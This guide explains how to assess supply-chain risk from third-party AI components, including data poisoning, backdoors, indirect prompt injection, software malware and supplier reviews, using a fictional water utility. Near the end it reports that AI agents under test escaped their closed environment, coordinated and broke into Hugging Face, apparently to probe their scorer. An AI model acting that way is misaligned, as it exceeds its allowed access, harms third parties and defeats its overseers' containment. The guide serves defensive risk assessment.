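# Assessing the supply-chain risk of third-party AI components in critical systems

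## What third-party AI components are and how they can fail

A third-party AI component is any part of an AI system that the organisation using it obtained from someone else. It may be a dataset, a trained model, a software library, a rack of servers or a service that answers requests over the internet. Most AI products combine parts from several companies, and a fault in one part can affect everyone who uses the product. This supply-chain risk can come from sabotage, mistakes or companies that stop maintaining what they sold.

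The risk is most serious for operators, the organisations that run power, water, health, transport and financial systems. An operator normally deals with a supplier, the company that sells the AI product. The developer, whoever trained the model inside the product, may be someone else, and the operator may never speak to them.

Sheh and Geappen (2025) compare AI with processed food in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*. Food manufacturers record the supplier and batch number of every ingredient, so they can trace a contaminated batch to its source and recall only the affected products. Sheh and Geappen write that comparable record-keeping for AI is still under development, and that end users tend to carry the most risk while knowing the least.

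### One product, from data to customer

Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026, is a convenient example because several companies' roles in it are public.

The supply chain begins with data. Sheh and Geappen distinguish between the people who create data, those who store it, those who define a collection, and those who train a model on the result. One organisation may do all of this for a small in-house dataset. For datasets drawn from the whole web, the party that defines the collection often distributes only a list of links. The material stays on other people's websites, so control over it can be spread across thousands of strangers. The site owners and the creators may not know that their material is in the dataset.

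The next step is training, in which a program adjusts a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model's outputs fit the data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, the model underneath Composer 2. Moonshot chose the data and the method, and it decides how much to disclose about both. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, meaning others can download the weights and run them.

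Cursor then fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 extensively, which means it trained the existing model further for a narrower purpose. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three phases of additional training on a large data mix, mostly code, to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Cursor also trained extra layers to make the model run faster. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. Composer 2's behaviour therefore depends on choices made at both Moonshot and Cursor.

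To turn weights into a product, the supplier adds an interface, software libraries and usually a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every request and the customer may never see. Someone must also run the model. According to a Moonshot statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through a host, Fireworks AI. A programmer who pays for Composer 2 signs up with Cursor but also depends on Moonshot, Fireworks and Nvidia, whose chips Cursor used for training.

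The division of work varies. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two sellers of legal assistants that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. OpenAI provides both the models and the computers for fine-tuning, so the sellers contribute data and expertise while OpenAI keeps much more control than Moonshot did. No one needs to see the whole chain in either arrangement, and *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the same point about AI supply chains in general. The later sections follow a fictional water utility that is buying a product containing three models, each with its own supply chain.

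### The five kinds of component

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) sorts AI components into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services, which is the usual way to divide them. It also lists questions to ask a vendor about each. The Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published the guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with seven partner agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

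Data includes the material a model was trained on and the material it uses while running. Its typical failure is data poisoning, in which someone alters this material so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Sheh and Geappen describe one method, which earlier researchers named split-view poisoning. The attacker finds an expired domain among a dataset's links, registers it and puts new content there. Anyone who then downloads the dataset gets the attacker's content. The Australian Signals Directorate states that adversaries already poison training data, though it names no victim. Data can also fail without an attacker, because web pages change and people label things wrongly.

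Models can contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A fault-prediction model with a backdoor might perform normally in every trial but report a failing machine as healthy whenever one unusual pattern of readings occurs. A model file can also contain malicious code that runs when a computer loads it, which is a separate problem that requires different checks.

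Software means the libraries and tools around the model. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers' release system for LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests to many different AI models, published a version containing malware that stole login credentials. The version was available for about two hours on PyPI, the public repository for Python code. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program in use did not use LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

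Infrastructure and hardware covers chips, servers, networks and the low-level software that drives them. The Australian Signals Directorate considers most of the risks here the same as those of any computer system, with some additions from specialised AI chips and their drivers. But the failures can look unfamiliar. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made the company's Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. No crash revealed the problem, and early complaints were hard to tell apart from the normal variation in user feedback.

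Third-party services are components that someone else runs, such as cloud storage or a hosted model, which customers use over a network. Sheh and Geappen describe a hypothetical hospital chatbot that sends some inputs to a specialised medical model. When that model is unavailable, the chatbot switches to a general one without telling the doctors, who continue to receive fluent answers. Sheh and Geappen suggest that the hospital could forbid the silent switch and require a visible notice, but only if it knew that there were two models.

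These categories overlap. A hosted model is a model and a service, and an operator has to ask about it as both.

### A model small enough to read

A toy example is enough to explain the remaining vocabulary. All its figures are invented. Suppose a model scores the fault risk of an electric motor from two sensor readings, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 0.7 × vibration + 0.3 × temperature

Consider a component that monitors a motor and raises a warning when a score passes 0.5. The score is 0.7 times the vibration reading plus 0.3 times the temperature reading. A motor with vibration 0.9 and temperature 0.2 scores 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69, which triggers the warning. If someone edits the file that stores the weights and changes the first weight to 0.1, the same motor scores 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15, and no warning appears.

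A hash would expose the edit. It is a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes, for practical purposes, whenever the file does. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters from a file of any size. Suppose the original file's hash begins 4e1c and the edited file's begins b907. An operator who downloads the edited file can compute its hash, compare it with the one the supplier published, and see that the files differ. If the hashes match, the file has integrity, meaning that it has not changed since a stated point, here when the supplier computed the hash. After an earlier compromise in March 2026, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed SHA-256 hashes for every release the maintainers had audited, so that users could make this comparison.

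Comparing a file's hash with the published one is reliable only if the published hash is authentic. An intruder who can replace the file on a supplier's website can probably replace the hash beside it. Digital signatures address this problem. The supplier signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for an edited file. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a given key approved that file.

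Provenance is the record of where a component came from and what was done to it. For the motor model, it would state which motors supplied the readings, who ran the training and who has modified the weights since. Nobody can work out this history from the file's hash. If one of the training motors had a broken temperature sensor, the weights were poor from the start, but the file will still match its hash and pass its signature check. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using hashes and signatures, but warns that they verify a file against its source and do not reveal changes made before publication.

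### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks whether a component is safe may mean any of four things.

1. Authenticity: is this the file the supplier published?
2. Composition: what is it made of?
3. Behaviour: does it do its job acceptably?
4. Upkeep: will the supplier keep it secure and available?

Suppliers sometimes offer evidence on one as though it settled the rest, and it never does.

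An authenticity check would not have caught the malicious LiteLLM release, which stole credentials. LiteLLM says that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" it, so the check would have correctly confirmed that the file came from the project. The March compromise had a similar result by a different route. PyPI (2026) reports that an access token leaked through a compromised tool, after which malicious versions appeared in the official repository under the package's real name.

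Composer 2 shows that a product can be authentic without its composition being disclosed. Its customers received the genuine product, but the launch announcement did not mention Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer found the connection within hours by routing the product's network traffic through a program on his own machine and reading the model's identifier. An operator that knows which model and version it depends on can watch for reports of problems with it. Gaps in this knowledge are common. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research finding that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked, and puts the number of models on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing them, at more than two million. Even a complete list of components would not settle how the product behaves.

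A behavioural test covers only what its author thought to measure. In July 2026, two LiteLLM releases broke a mechanism that reuses earlier work on long prompts. Requests still succeeded and the answers were correct, but affected customers' daily spending doubled or tripled. No attacker was involved, and both releases would have passed a test that graded the answers.

Upkeep is the hardest to check because it concerns the future. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the October attack to 27 May, when a colleague's commit exposed a master key in a public repository. The company noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled that one, and an attacker used it on 10 October. An operator that examined LiteLLM in June could have confirmed the signature, listed the parts and tested the program thoroughly,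 with good results each time, while the key still worked. Upkeep also includes availability. In September, a defect in another release combined with a failure in one large customer's own systems to take down that customer's servers repeatedly over two days.

The reverse also holds. A supplier with excellent security can sell a model that predicts faults badly.

### How AI differs from ordinary software

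Most of these failures could also happen with ordinary software, and some did happen in ordinary software used alongside a model. But AI makes checking harder in a few ways.

An engineer can read a conventional program, so a careful reviewer has a chance of finding a line of code that suppresses an alarm. Even when the supplier withholds the source code, analysts can translate much of the finished program back into readable instructions. The motor model above is also readable, because it has only two weights. A large language model has billions, and no tool can derive from them a full account of what the model will do. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends techniques for explaining models but describes the field as still evolving. In practice, operators rely on testing instead, which covers only a sample of the model's behaviour and will probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

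Data also determines behavior that code would determine in an ordinary program. Where a programmer would write the rule "warn above 90 degrees", a training process derives a rule from examples. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the rule without changing the code, and a review of the code alone will not catch it. Data continues to influence the system after training. Sheh and Geappen count as data the documents that a system looks up and the material that users paste into a request. A language model may wrongly process part of this material as an instruction, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. For example, a sentence planted in a maintenance manual could, in principle, redirect a system that consults the manual.

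Hosted models can change without any action by the customer. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code complained for about a month that it had got worse. ice-ice-bear's *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), an engineer's reading of the company's explanation, lists three causes: a changed default setting, a caching bug and a line in the system prompt that cut scores on one evaluation by 3%. The direct connection to the models was unaffected. The problems were in the layers around the model, so knowing its name would not have helped. One user quoted by InfoQ (2026) said that changing the prompt underneath published test results "feels deceptive". The Decoder reports that Anthropic has since promised to run every system-prompt change through a broad set of tests.

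Hosted models, like other online software, can change without warning, but a slightly worse answer is harder to notice than a missing button. A person talking with a model may notice the decline and correct for it. An automated process that feeds the model's output into the next step will not, unless someone has arranged to measure the decline. An operator using a hosted model does not have the model file, so it cannot record the file's hash or keep a copy. An operator running an open-weight model on its own machines can do both and leave the model unchanged until there is a reason to replace it, but it must handle updates itself.

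## Listing the AI components and deciding how closely to check each

An operator first has to find out where it already uses AI, which outsiders have found hard to tell. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed reports on AI in US energy, water and finance, and often could not tell what type of AI a company meant or whether it was already in use. They found no explicit example of generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

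That last finding is probably out of date. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution*, a 2026 article from a company that sells security for industrial systems, describes early adopters putting AI directly into operations, including some early deployments of AI agents that make decisions at sites such as battery and wind farms.

### Finding AI that nobody ordered

AI can enter an organisation without being purchased. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a tablet that runs medical recording software. An update adds an AI-enhanced predictive keyboard, and the person filling in patient records may not notice the change at once. Staff also bring AI in, for instance by having a chatbot summarise work emails.

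Industrial equipment has the same problem. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, notes that some devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. It also lists typical AI uses at each level of an industrial network. Some controllers near the machinery run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies. Above them, models may monitor the supervisory screens for early signs of trouble. Predictive maintenance usually runs on the site-wide systems, and language models mostly run on the business network. An assessor can use this list to search for AI components, working up through the levels and asking at each one which products have changed since the operator bought them.

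Idaho National Laboratory's *SCADA (Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition) AI/ML Software Landscape* (2026) is a table of AI features in supervisory control products that can suggest where to look first. The laboratory compiled it with an AI model and warns that it may contain errors, so a product's absence from the table doesn't show that it has no AI features.

The next step is to send every existing supplier written questions. CISA suggests asking what AI features a product has, where the models run, whether the product works without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and how the operator can switch the AI off. Operators can check the answers against network traffic, which is how a developer traced Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5. But a model that runs entirely on a device may send nothing, and if a supplier relays requests through its own servers, the traffic will show only the supplier's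 address.

Someone also has to be responsible for the list. One participant in the workshop behind Crichton and colleagues' report described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives pass to one another.

### Tracing each product to the organisations behind it

Sheh and Geappen's taxonomy for this job divides the AI supply chain into four parts and names the roles people or companies play in each, 15 in all. The column headings below are simplified.

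| | Makes it | Assembles or sets it up | Stores or runs it | Uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Creator | Aggregator | Host | User |
| Model | Creator | (none) | Host | User |
| Program | Developer | Integrator | Host | User |
| Infrastructure | Developer | Integrator | Host | User |

"Program" means any code that someone engineered rather than trained. There is no row for services, so a hosted model goes in the model row. The integrator sets up the program, sometimes including its system prompt, and is often the only party the operator deals with. Organisations may fill several roles or share one. Filters that a developer builds into a model count as part of the model, since outsiders often cannot tell the two apart.

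The taxonomy is meant to show a non-specialist whom to ask about each risk. It does not require tracing everything to its origin. Sheh and Geappen point out that someone buying organic ice cream does not investigate the hay that fed the cow. An assessor can sensibly stop when the next answer would not change the decision.

The taxonomy's creators have not yet tested whether it is useful, and it has no obvious place for companies that only resell a product or for a developer's owner. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand cyber security centre's (NCSC-NZ) copy of guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, fills part of that gap. It tells organisations to identify distributors, retailers and subcontractors too, and warns that control of a supplier can change over time.

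### The water utility

This case and its figures are fictional. The utility supplies water to 200,000 people through 40 pumping stations with 150 pumps. Its crews service the pumps on a fixed schedule. A supplier offers a product that would read vibration, temperature, motor current and flow from the utility's sensor database and show the crews which pumps need attention.

The product contains three models. A fault-prediction model gives every pump an hourly risk score. When a score is high, an open-weight language model reads the manuals and repair history, then suggests likely causes and what to inspect. A hosted model turns these suggestions into a draft work order listing parts, tools and hours, which a human planner approves or rejects.

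None of this software can start or stop a pump, but it can still do harm because the utility plans to stop scheduling pump visits by calendar, and crews will stop visiting pumps that the product scores as healthy.

The supplier's first answers produce this dependency list:

| | Fault-prediction model | On-site language model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model creator | Supplier | Developer A, then supplier (fine-tuning) | Developer B |
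| Training data | Sensor readings and repair records from other utilities; names unknown | Developer A's data unknown; supplier's own repair reports | Unknown |
| Data it reads in use | Utility's sensor readings | Manuals, repair history, risk scores | Warning, pump details, suggested causes |
| Model host | Utility, on its own server | Utility, on the same server | Cloud company; location unknown |
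| Program integrator | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| Who can change it | Supplier, through its update service | Supplier, through its update service | Developer B, at any time |
| Subcontractors | Contractor that labelled the faults; name unknown | None declared | Cloud company |

Each "unknown" in the list marks a fact that the assessors need but could not obtain. This is better than a blank cell, which a later reader might take to mean that nothing was there. The list should also give exact model versions, which the supplier can provide in an AI bill of materials.

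The update service belongs on the list as a separate component, even though it makes no predictions, because whoever controls it can replace both on-site models.

The assessor also writes to the utility's existing suppliers. One replies that last spring's update to the alarm-display software added overnight summaries written by Developer B's hosted model. The utility has been depending on Developer B for months without knowing it.

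### Ranking by consequence

A utility cannot examine every AI component with equal care. Crichton and colleagues note that water utilities typically have smaller technical staffs than banks. The assessor therefore decides how closely to check each component by asking what harm a wrong or malicious output could cause, what the component can read or control, how soon someone would notice a failure, and how easily the utility could replace the component.

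The fault-prediction model needs close checking. If it scores a failing pump as healthy, nobody inspects the pump, and the first sign of the error may be a dry main. A fictional CISA assessment of predictive maintenance for a generator lists only one risk, premature replacement of equipment. At a station without a spare pump, a missed failure would be far worse. Returning to scheduled inspections would also take months once the utility had cut its inspection crews.

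Bad advice from the on-site language model is easier to catch because it goes to a technician standing at the pump. But the model runs inside the utility's network, so malicious code in its file could read anything the server can read. The hosted model has no such access. Crews discover its mistakes when they arrive with the wrong seal. Planners could stop using it and go back to writing orders by hand the next day.

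Many organisations would now score each component from 1 to 5 on a few scales and multiply the scores. Suppose the utility uses two scales:

| Score | Cost of one failure | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under €1,000 | Less than once in 10 years |
| 2 | €1,000 to €10,000 | Once in 1 to 10 years |
| 3 | €10,000 to €100,000 | 1 to 10 times a year |
| 4 | €100,000 to €1 million | 10 to 100 times a year |
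| 5 | Over €1 million | More than 100 times a year |

The utility guesses that the fault-prediction model will miss a serious failure once in 20 years, at a cost of €2 million, which is an average yearly loss of €2 million ÷ 20 = €100,000. The hosted model will cause 20 wasted visits a year at €1,500 each, an average yearly loss of 20 × €1,500 = €30,000. The fault-prediction model scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the hosted model scores 2 × 4 = 8, so the scores rank them in the wrong order.

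This happens because the scores are only labels for ranges. Moving from 4 to 5 on the cost scale can mean a tenfold increase in cost, but it raises the product by only a quarter. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that such scales show which of two things is larger but not by how much, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. Adding the scores here would give 6 for both models, which is less wrong but doesn't help to choose between them.

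Real schemes have this fault too. Krisper repeats an example based on a US military safety standard. In it, a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, gets a medium rating, while a leak of ten pounds once a week gets a high one.

Scores for how easily someone would notice a failure cause more trouble. Krisper objects that a good detectability score can lower the total without making the hazard any smaller. AI developers use such formulas too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer's framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score from 1 to 64 but does not make clear how the numbers are determined. Early detection belongs in the cost estimate instead, because an error caught in a day costs less than one that lasts for months.

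Krisper recommends estimating real quantities as ranges. The utility's guesses look like this:

| Component | Cost of one failure | Frequency | Expected loss per year | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-prediction model | €500,000 to €5 million | Once in 10 to 50 years | €10,000 to €500,000 | Deep |
| Update service | €1 million to €10 million | Once in 50 to 500 years | €2,000 to €200,000 | Deep |
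| On-site language model | €5,000 to €100,000 | Once in 1 to 5 years | €1,000 to €100,000 | Standard |
| Hosted model | €500 to €3,000 | 10 to 40 times a year | €5,000 to €120,000 | Light |

The lowest expected loss combines the cheapest failure with the lowest frequency, and the highest combines the costliest failure with the highest frequency. Both combinations are unlikely. Krisper describes a fuller method, in which a program draws values from the ranges many times and plots a curve showing how likely the loss is to exceed each amount. Managers can then compare the curve with the losses they are willing to accept.

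The ranges overlap heavily, which a single score would have hidden. They also show why the assessor should not rely on the average alone. The hosted model may cost more in a typical year than the update service, but its losses are small and frequent, so the utility can count them within months and stop using the model if they are too high. A malicious update might come once in a century and cost €10 million. Nobody has a reliable frequency for this kind of sabotage, so the last figure in the update service's row is little better than a guess, and the assessor gives more weight to the cost.

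A light check establishes who made a component, which version is in use and what data leaves the site. A standard check also verifies the files and tests the component on the utility's own cases. A deep check also examines the history of the training data, searches for hidden behaviour and looks more closely at the supplier's own security. The hosted model keeps its light rating only if work orders carry pump numbers and leave out station addresses, because a list of failing pumps and their locations would help an attacker. If the product cannot do this, the hosted model needs a standard check.

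### When several products rest on one developer

An assessor who ranks components one at a time will miss the suppliers they share. For example, an outage at Developer B would stop both the draft work orders and the overnight alarm summaries. The assessor can find these shared suppliers by sorting the dependency list by developer, host and cloud company instead of by product.

EU financial regulators do something similar for a whole sector. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they began with registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. They designated 19 providers as critical, and Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists concentration of reliance among the criteria. A utility cannot see its neighbours' contracts, so it may never learn that they all use the same developer. Some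 dependencies are beyond any operator's power to change. Sheh and Geappen cite research showing that Nvidia's chips have few alternatives and that Nvidia itself relies on one manufacturer, TSMC.

Buying from a second developer helps with outages if the two do not use the same cloud, but it helps less with mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of their shared errors, although the researchers knew of no public link between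 them.

These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose when both fail. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether models fail together. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means they rose and fell exactly in step. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which makes the exact figures less certain. Neither study involved anything like pump maintenance.

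Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another, and the graders overrated models weaker than themselves because the graders and the weaker models shared some wrong answers. The utility should therefore not treat the hosted model's approval of the on-site model's advice as an independent check.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that an audit has to measure how the models behave and compare the result with failures that matter. The utility could do this on a small scale by testing both language models on 200 past pump faults with known causes. If each model misdiagnoses 20 faults and the errors are independent, both should misdiagnose about two of the same faults. If they share 12 misdiagnosed faults, the second model is a poor backup for the first, regardless of who made it.

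## Reviewing the supplier's security

The ranking shows which supplier's security matters most to the utility. The supplier of the pump-maintenance product comes first because it builds the fault-prediction model and controls the update service, both of which the utility has marked for a deep check. A security review is meant to establish whether the supplier can keep intruders out, and whether it would notice and recover if one got in.

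The reviewer sends written questions, reads the documents that support the answers, and interviews engineers or watches tests where the documents are not enough. The reviewer then writes up the findings and checks that the supplier fixes any problems. Many reviews stop after the documents. This is a weakness, because a supplier that wants the sale has an incentive to give favorable answers.

### Questions with checkable answers

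The joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, which New Zealand's NCSC also publishes, contains ten "key questions" about AI components. They cover the subject well, but half are about how the supplier "ensures" something, which a supplier can answer with general reassurances. A reviewer learns more by asking for a fact, a date or a record. The table adapts the questions to the pump product and merges two about malicious code, and all the answers in it are invented.

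| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Evidence for the strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from, and how did you check it? | "Trusted industry partners." | Eleven utilities, 2019 to 2025. Two people labelled each fault and disagreed on 6%. | List of sources, log of disagreements |
| How would you know if someone had altered the data? | "Our database is secure." | We hash each batch on arrival and check it again before training. | Hash log for the latest training run |
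| What could a thief learn about our pumps from your data or model? | "We anonymise everything." | We remove station names. An outside tester tried to extract readings from the model. | Tester's report, sample of stored records |
| How do you know the model files carry no malicious code? | "We run antivirus." | The weights are in a format that cannot run code, and we scan the rest of the package. | File list and scan results for the version on sale |
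| Who can change the weights after training? | "Authorised staff only." | Two engineers, who must both approve. We then repeat the tests. | Access list, last three approvals |
| What does the model do with readings unlike any it has seen? | "It is very robust." | It gives no score and reports a sensor problem. | A test with deliberately faulty readings |
| How fast do you fix vulnerable software libraries? | "Promptly." | Within seven days if critical. We missed that twice last year. | Dates of every critical fix |
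| What could an intruder reach from a machine that runs your models? | "We use a leading cloud." | Only the training network. A tester confirmed this in March. | Network diagram, test report |
| Which other companies can reach our data or your product? | "All our partners meet our standards." | Five companies. We last reviewed them in May. | List of each company's access, two sample reviews |

The supplier's admission that it missed two deadlines makes that answer more believable, because it could only know the number if it had kept count.

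### What the certificates cover

Suppliers often reply to a questionnaire by attaching certificates and reports. An AI supplier is likely to offer some of these five.

| Document | What it examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm tests security controls against criteria from the US accountants' institute. Type 1 covers their design on one date. Type 2 also covers how they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. | Systems outside the company's own description, and often its subcontractors |
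| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Whether the company has a working system for assessing security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them | Whether a particular product is secure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A similar management system for AI, including assessments of its effects on people | Whether a particular model is accurate or free of backdoors |
| Penetration test | What hired testers could break into, within agreed systems and an agreed time | Anything off limits or changed since, and usually the model's behaviour |
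| Cloud Security Alliance's AI questionnaire | The company's own answers about its AI controls, based on a catalogue of 243 control objectives | Independent proof that the answers are true |

What a security certificate covers matters more than whether the supplier has one. In the Hugging Face forum post *Does Hugging Face have ISO/IEC 27001?*, a customer called Synergyglobal asked which of the platform's services a certificate would cover, which edition of the standard it used, who issued it and when it expired. Those are the right questions, but a SOC 2 report requires a few more checks. Companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified", but the auditor delivers a report with an opinion, and it can list controls that failed. It also lists duties that the auditor assumes customers will carry out. If the audit period ended months ago, the supplier may offer a letter stating that nothing important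 has changed since, but the letter is only the supplier's own claim.

In the fictional case, the supplier sends a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report and a penetration test. Both are genuine and favourable, and both cover the web portal where planners approve work orders. Neither covers the update service, so the utility's largest security question remains open.

Standards written for AI could eventually make such gaps easier to spot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST took comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and planned a fuller draft for that year, but in mid-November the project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". A supplier that advertises compliance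 with the profile is therefore complying with a draft. The project page is titled *Cyber SI Profile* because NIST (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" where it used to write AI.

Around the turn of 2026, ETSI, a European standards body, made its baseline security requirements for AI models and systems a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard's 13 principles cover the stages from design to disposal and include securing the supply chain and documenting data, models and prompts. A reviewer can ask a supplier to show how it meets each principle.

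### Interviews, tests and findings

An interview is most useful with the person who does the work. The reviewer picks an important answer and asks for a demonstration of what it describes. For example, an engineer could bring up the last serious security alert and go through the response minute by minute until someone closed it. Any written question about key management would probably have missed LiteLLM's exposed key, which the company marked for cancellation but never cancelled. Asking the company to try the last five exposed keys and show that each one fails might have caught it.

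The utility asks the supplier to demonstrate an update (the details are again invented). During the call it emerges that any of nine engineers can publish a new fault-prediction model from a laptop, without a second person's approval. The reviewer records the finding in a form that someone can later check:

- Problem: one stolen laptop could put a false model on the utility's server.
- Fix: two people must approve each release, from a dedicated machine.
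- Deadline: before installation.
- Proof: one engineer tries to publish alone, while the reviewer watches, and fails.

The last line matters because an email saying a problem is "fixed" is, like a questionnaire answer, only the supplier's claim. If the supplier refuses the demonstration, the reviewer records the result as missing and doesn't guess what it would have been.

### Can an outside score predict a breach?

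All this takes time, so several companies sell a faster alternative, a security rating computed from what anyone can observe over the internet, such as badly configured servers or spam coming from a company's network. These ratings don't depend on the supplier's cooperation or on its claims about its own security.

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tested whether outside measurements of an organisation's network can predict security incidents. They used 258 such measurements and more than 1,000 incident reports from mid-2013 to the end of 2014 to train a program to identify organisations that later had a reported incident. The program caught 90% of these organisations and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

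Because breaches are uncommon, most suppliers flagged by even a rating this accurate won't have one. Suppose it covers 1,000 suppliers, of which 2% will have a breach this year (an invented rate). It flags 18 of the 20 that will be breached, along with 98 of the 980 that won't, so only 18 of the 116 flagged suppliers, about 16%, have a breach. A flagged supplier is about eight times as likely to be breached as the average supplier, which is a good reason to review it more closely but not to reject it.

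The result is also more than ten years old and concerns the researchers' own program, not any rating now on sale. A small AI company that rents all its computers from a cloud provider leaves fewer traces of its own to measure. The researchers used no questionnaire answers, so their accuracy figures do not justify treating a questionnaire score as a forecast. The utility can use a rating to decide which suppliers to review first. A rating would add little for the pump product, because the utility already knows that the update service needs a deep check.

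### The stolen Drift tokens

Two recent break-ins help show what a careful review can and can't find. The first involved Drift, a chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Drift could read and write records in a customer's Salesforce account, the database where many companies keep sales and support records. To do this, it held an access token for each customer, a string of characters that lets one program use another without a password.

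An intruder had access between March and June 2025 to the GitHub account where Salesloft, Drift's owner, stored code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and later got into Drift's Amazon cloud systems, which held customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google's threat analysts estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found in the stolen data 104 Cloudflare access tokens that customers had pasted into support requests.

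The chatbot's model had nothing to do with it. A review that concentrated on AI questions would have missed the danger entirely.

A reviewer who visited Salesloft in May could have asked for a list of guest users in its code repositories and the name of the employee responsible for each. That might have exposed the intruder, though few customers would think to ask. Answers to more ordinary questions, such as where Drift kept the tokens, how long they lasted and whether they worked from any computer, would have shown how much one theft could yield. But the most useful facts were in the customer's own Salesforce settings, where it could see what Drift had permission to read and reduce that access without asking Salesloft anything.

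The water utility has to worry about the same kind of connection, because the pump product needs a token to put draft work orders into the utility's maintenance system. The supplier's standard setup would let that token read and edit every record (an invented detail). Creating drafts requires much less access, so the utility issues a token that can only create drafts. It sends the repair history that the on-site model needs by a separate route inside the network.

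### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fictional supplier downloaded Developer A's open-weight model from Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's security matters to the utility even though the two have no contract.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into it. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluation group. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that scored their work. The counts are approximate because METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records.

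Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents got in by uploading a dataset that caused Hugging Face's machines to run their commands. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models, and it verified that its published software was clean.

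A review of certificates would have raised no alarm. Hugging Face's *Security* page already described the company as SOC 2 Type 2 certified in July 2024, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* did so in July 2026. Whether an auditor had looked at the dataset-processing machines would depend on the scope of the report. The company's list of repairs is a better guide to what a reviewer could have asked in June:

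| What Hugging Face changed afterwards | What a reviewer could have asked before |
|---|---|
| Closed the routes by which a dataset could run code | Do you ever run code from files that strangers upload? |
| Replaced affected credentials | Which credentials can those machines read, and how quickly can you replace them all? |
| Tightened controls on its groups of machines | What stops one compromised machine from taking over others? |
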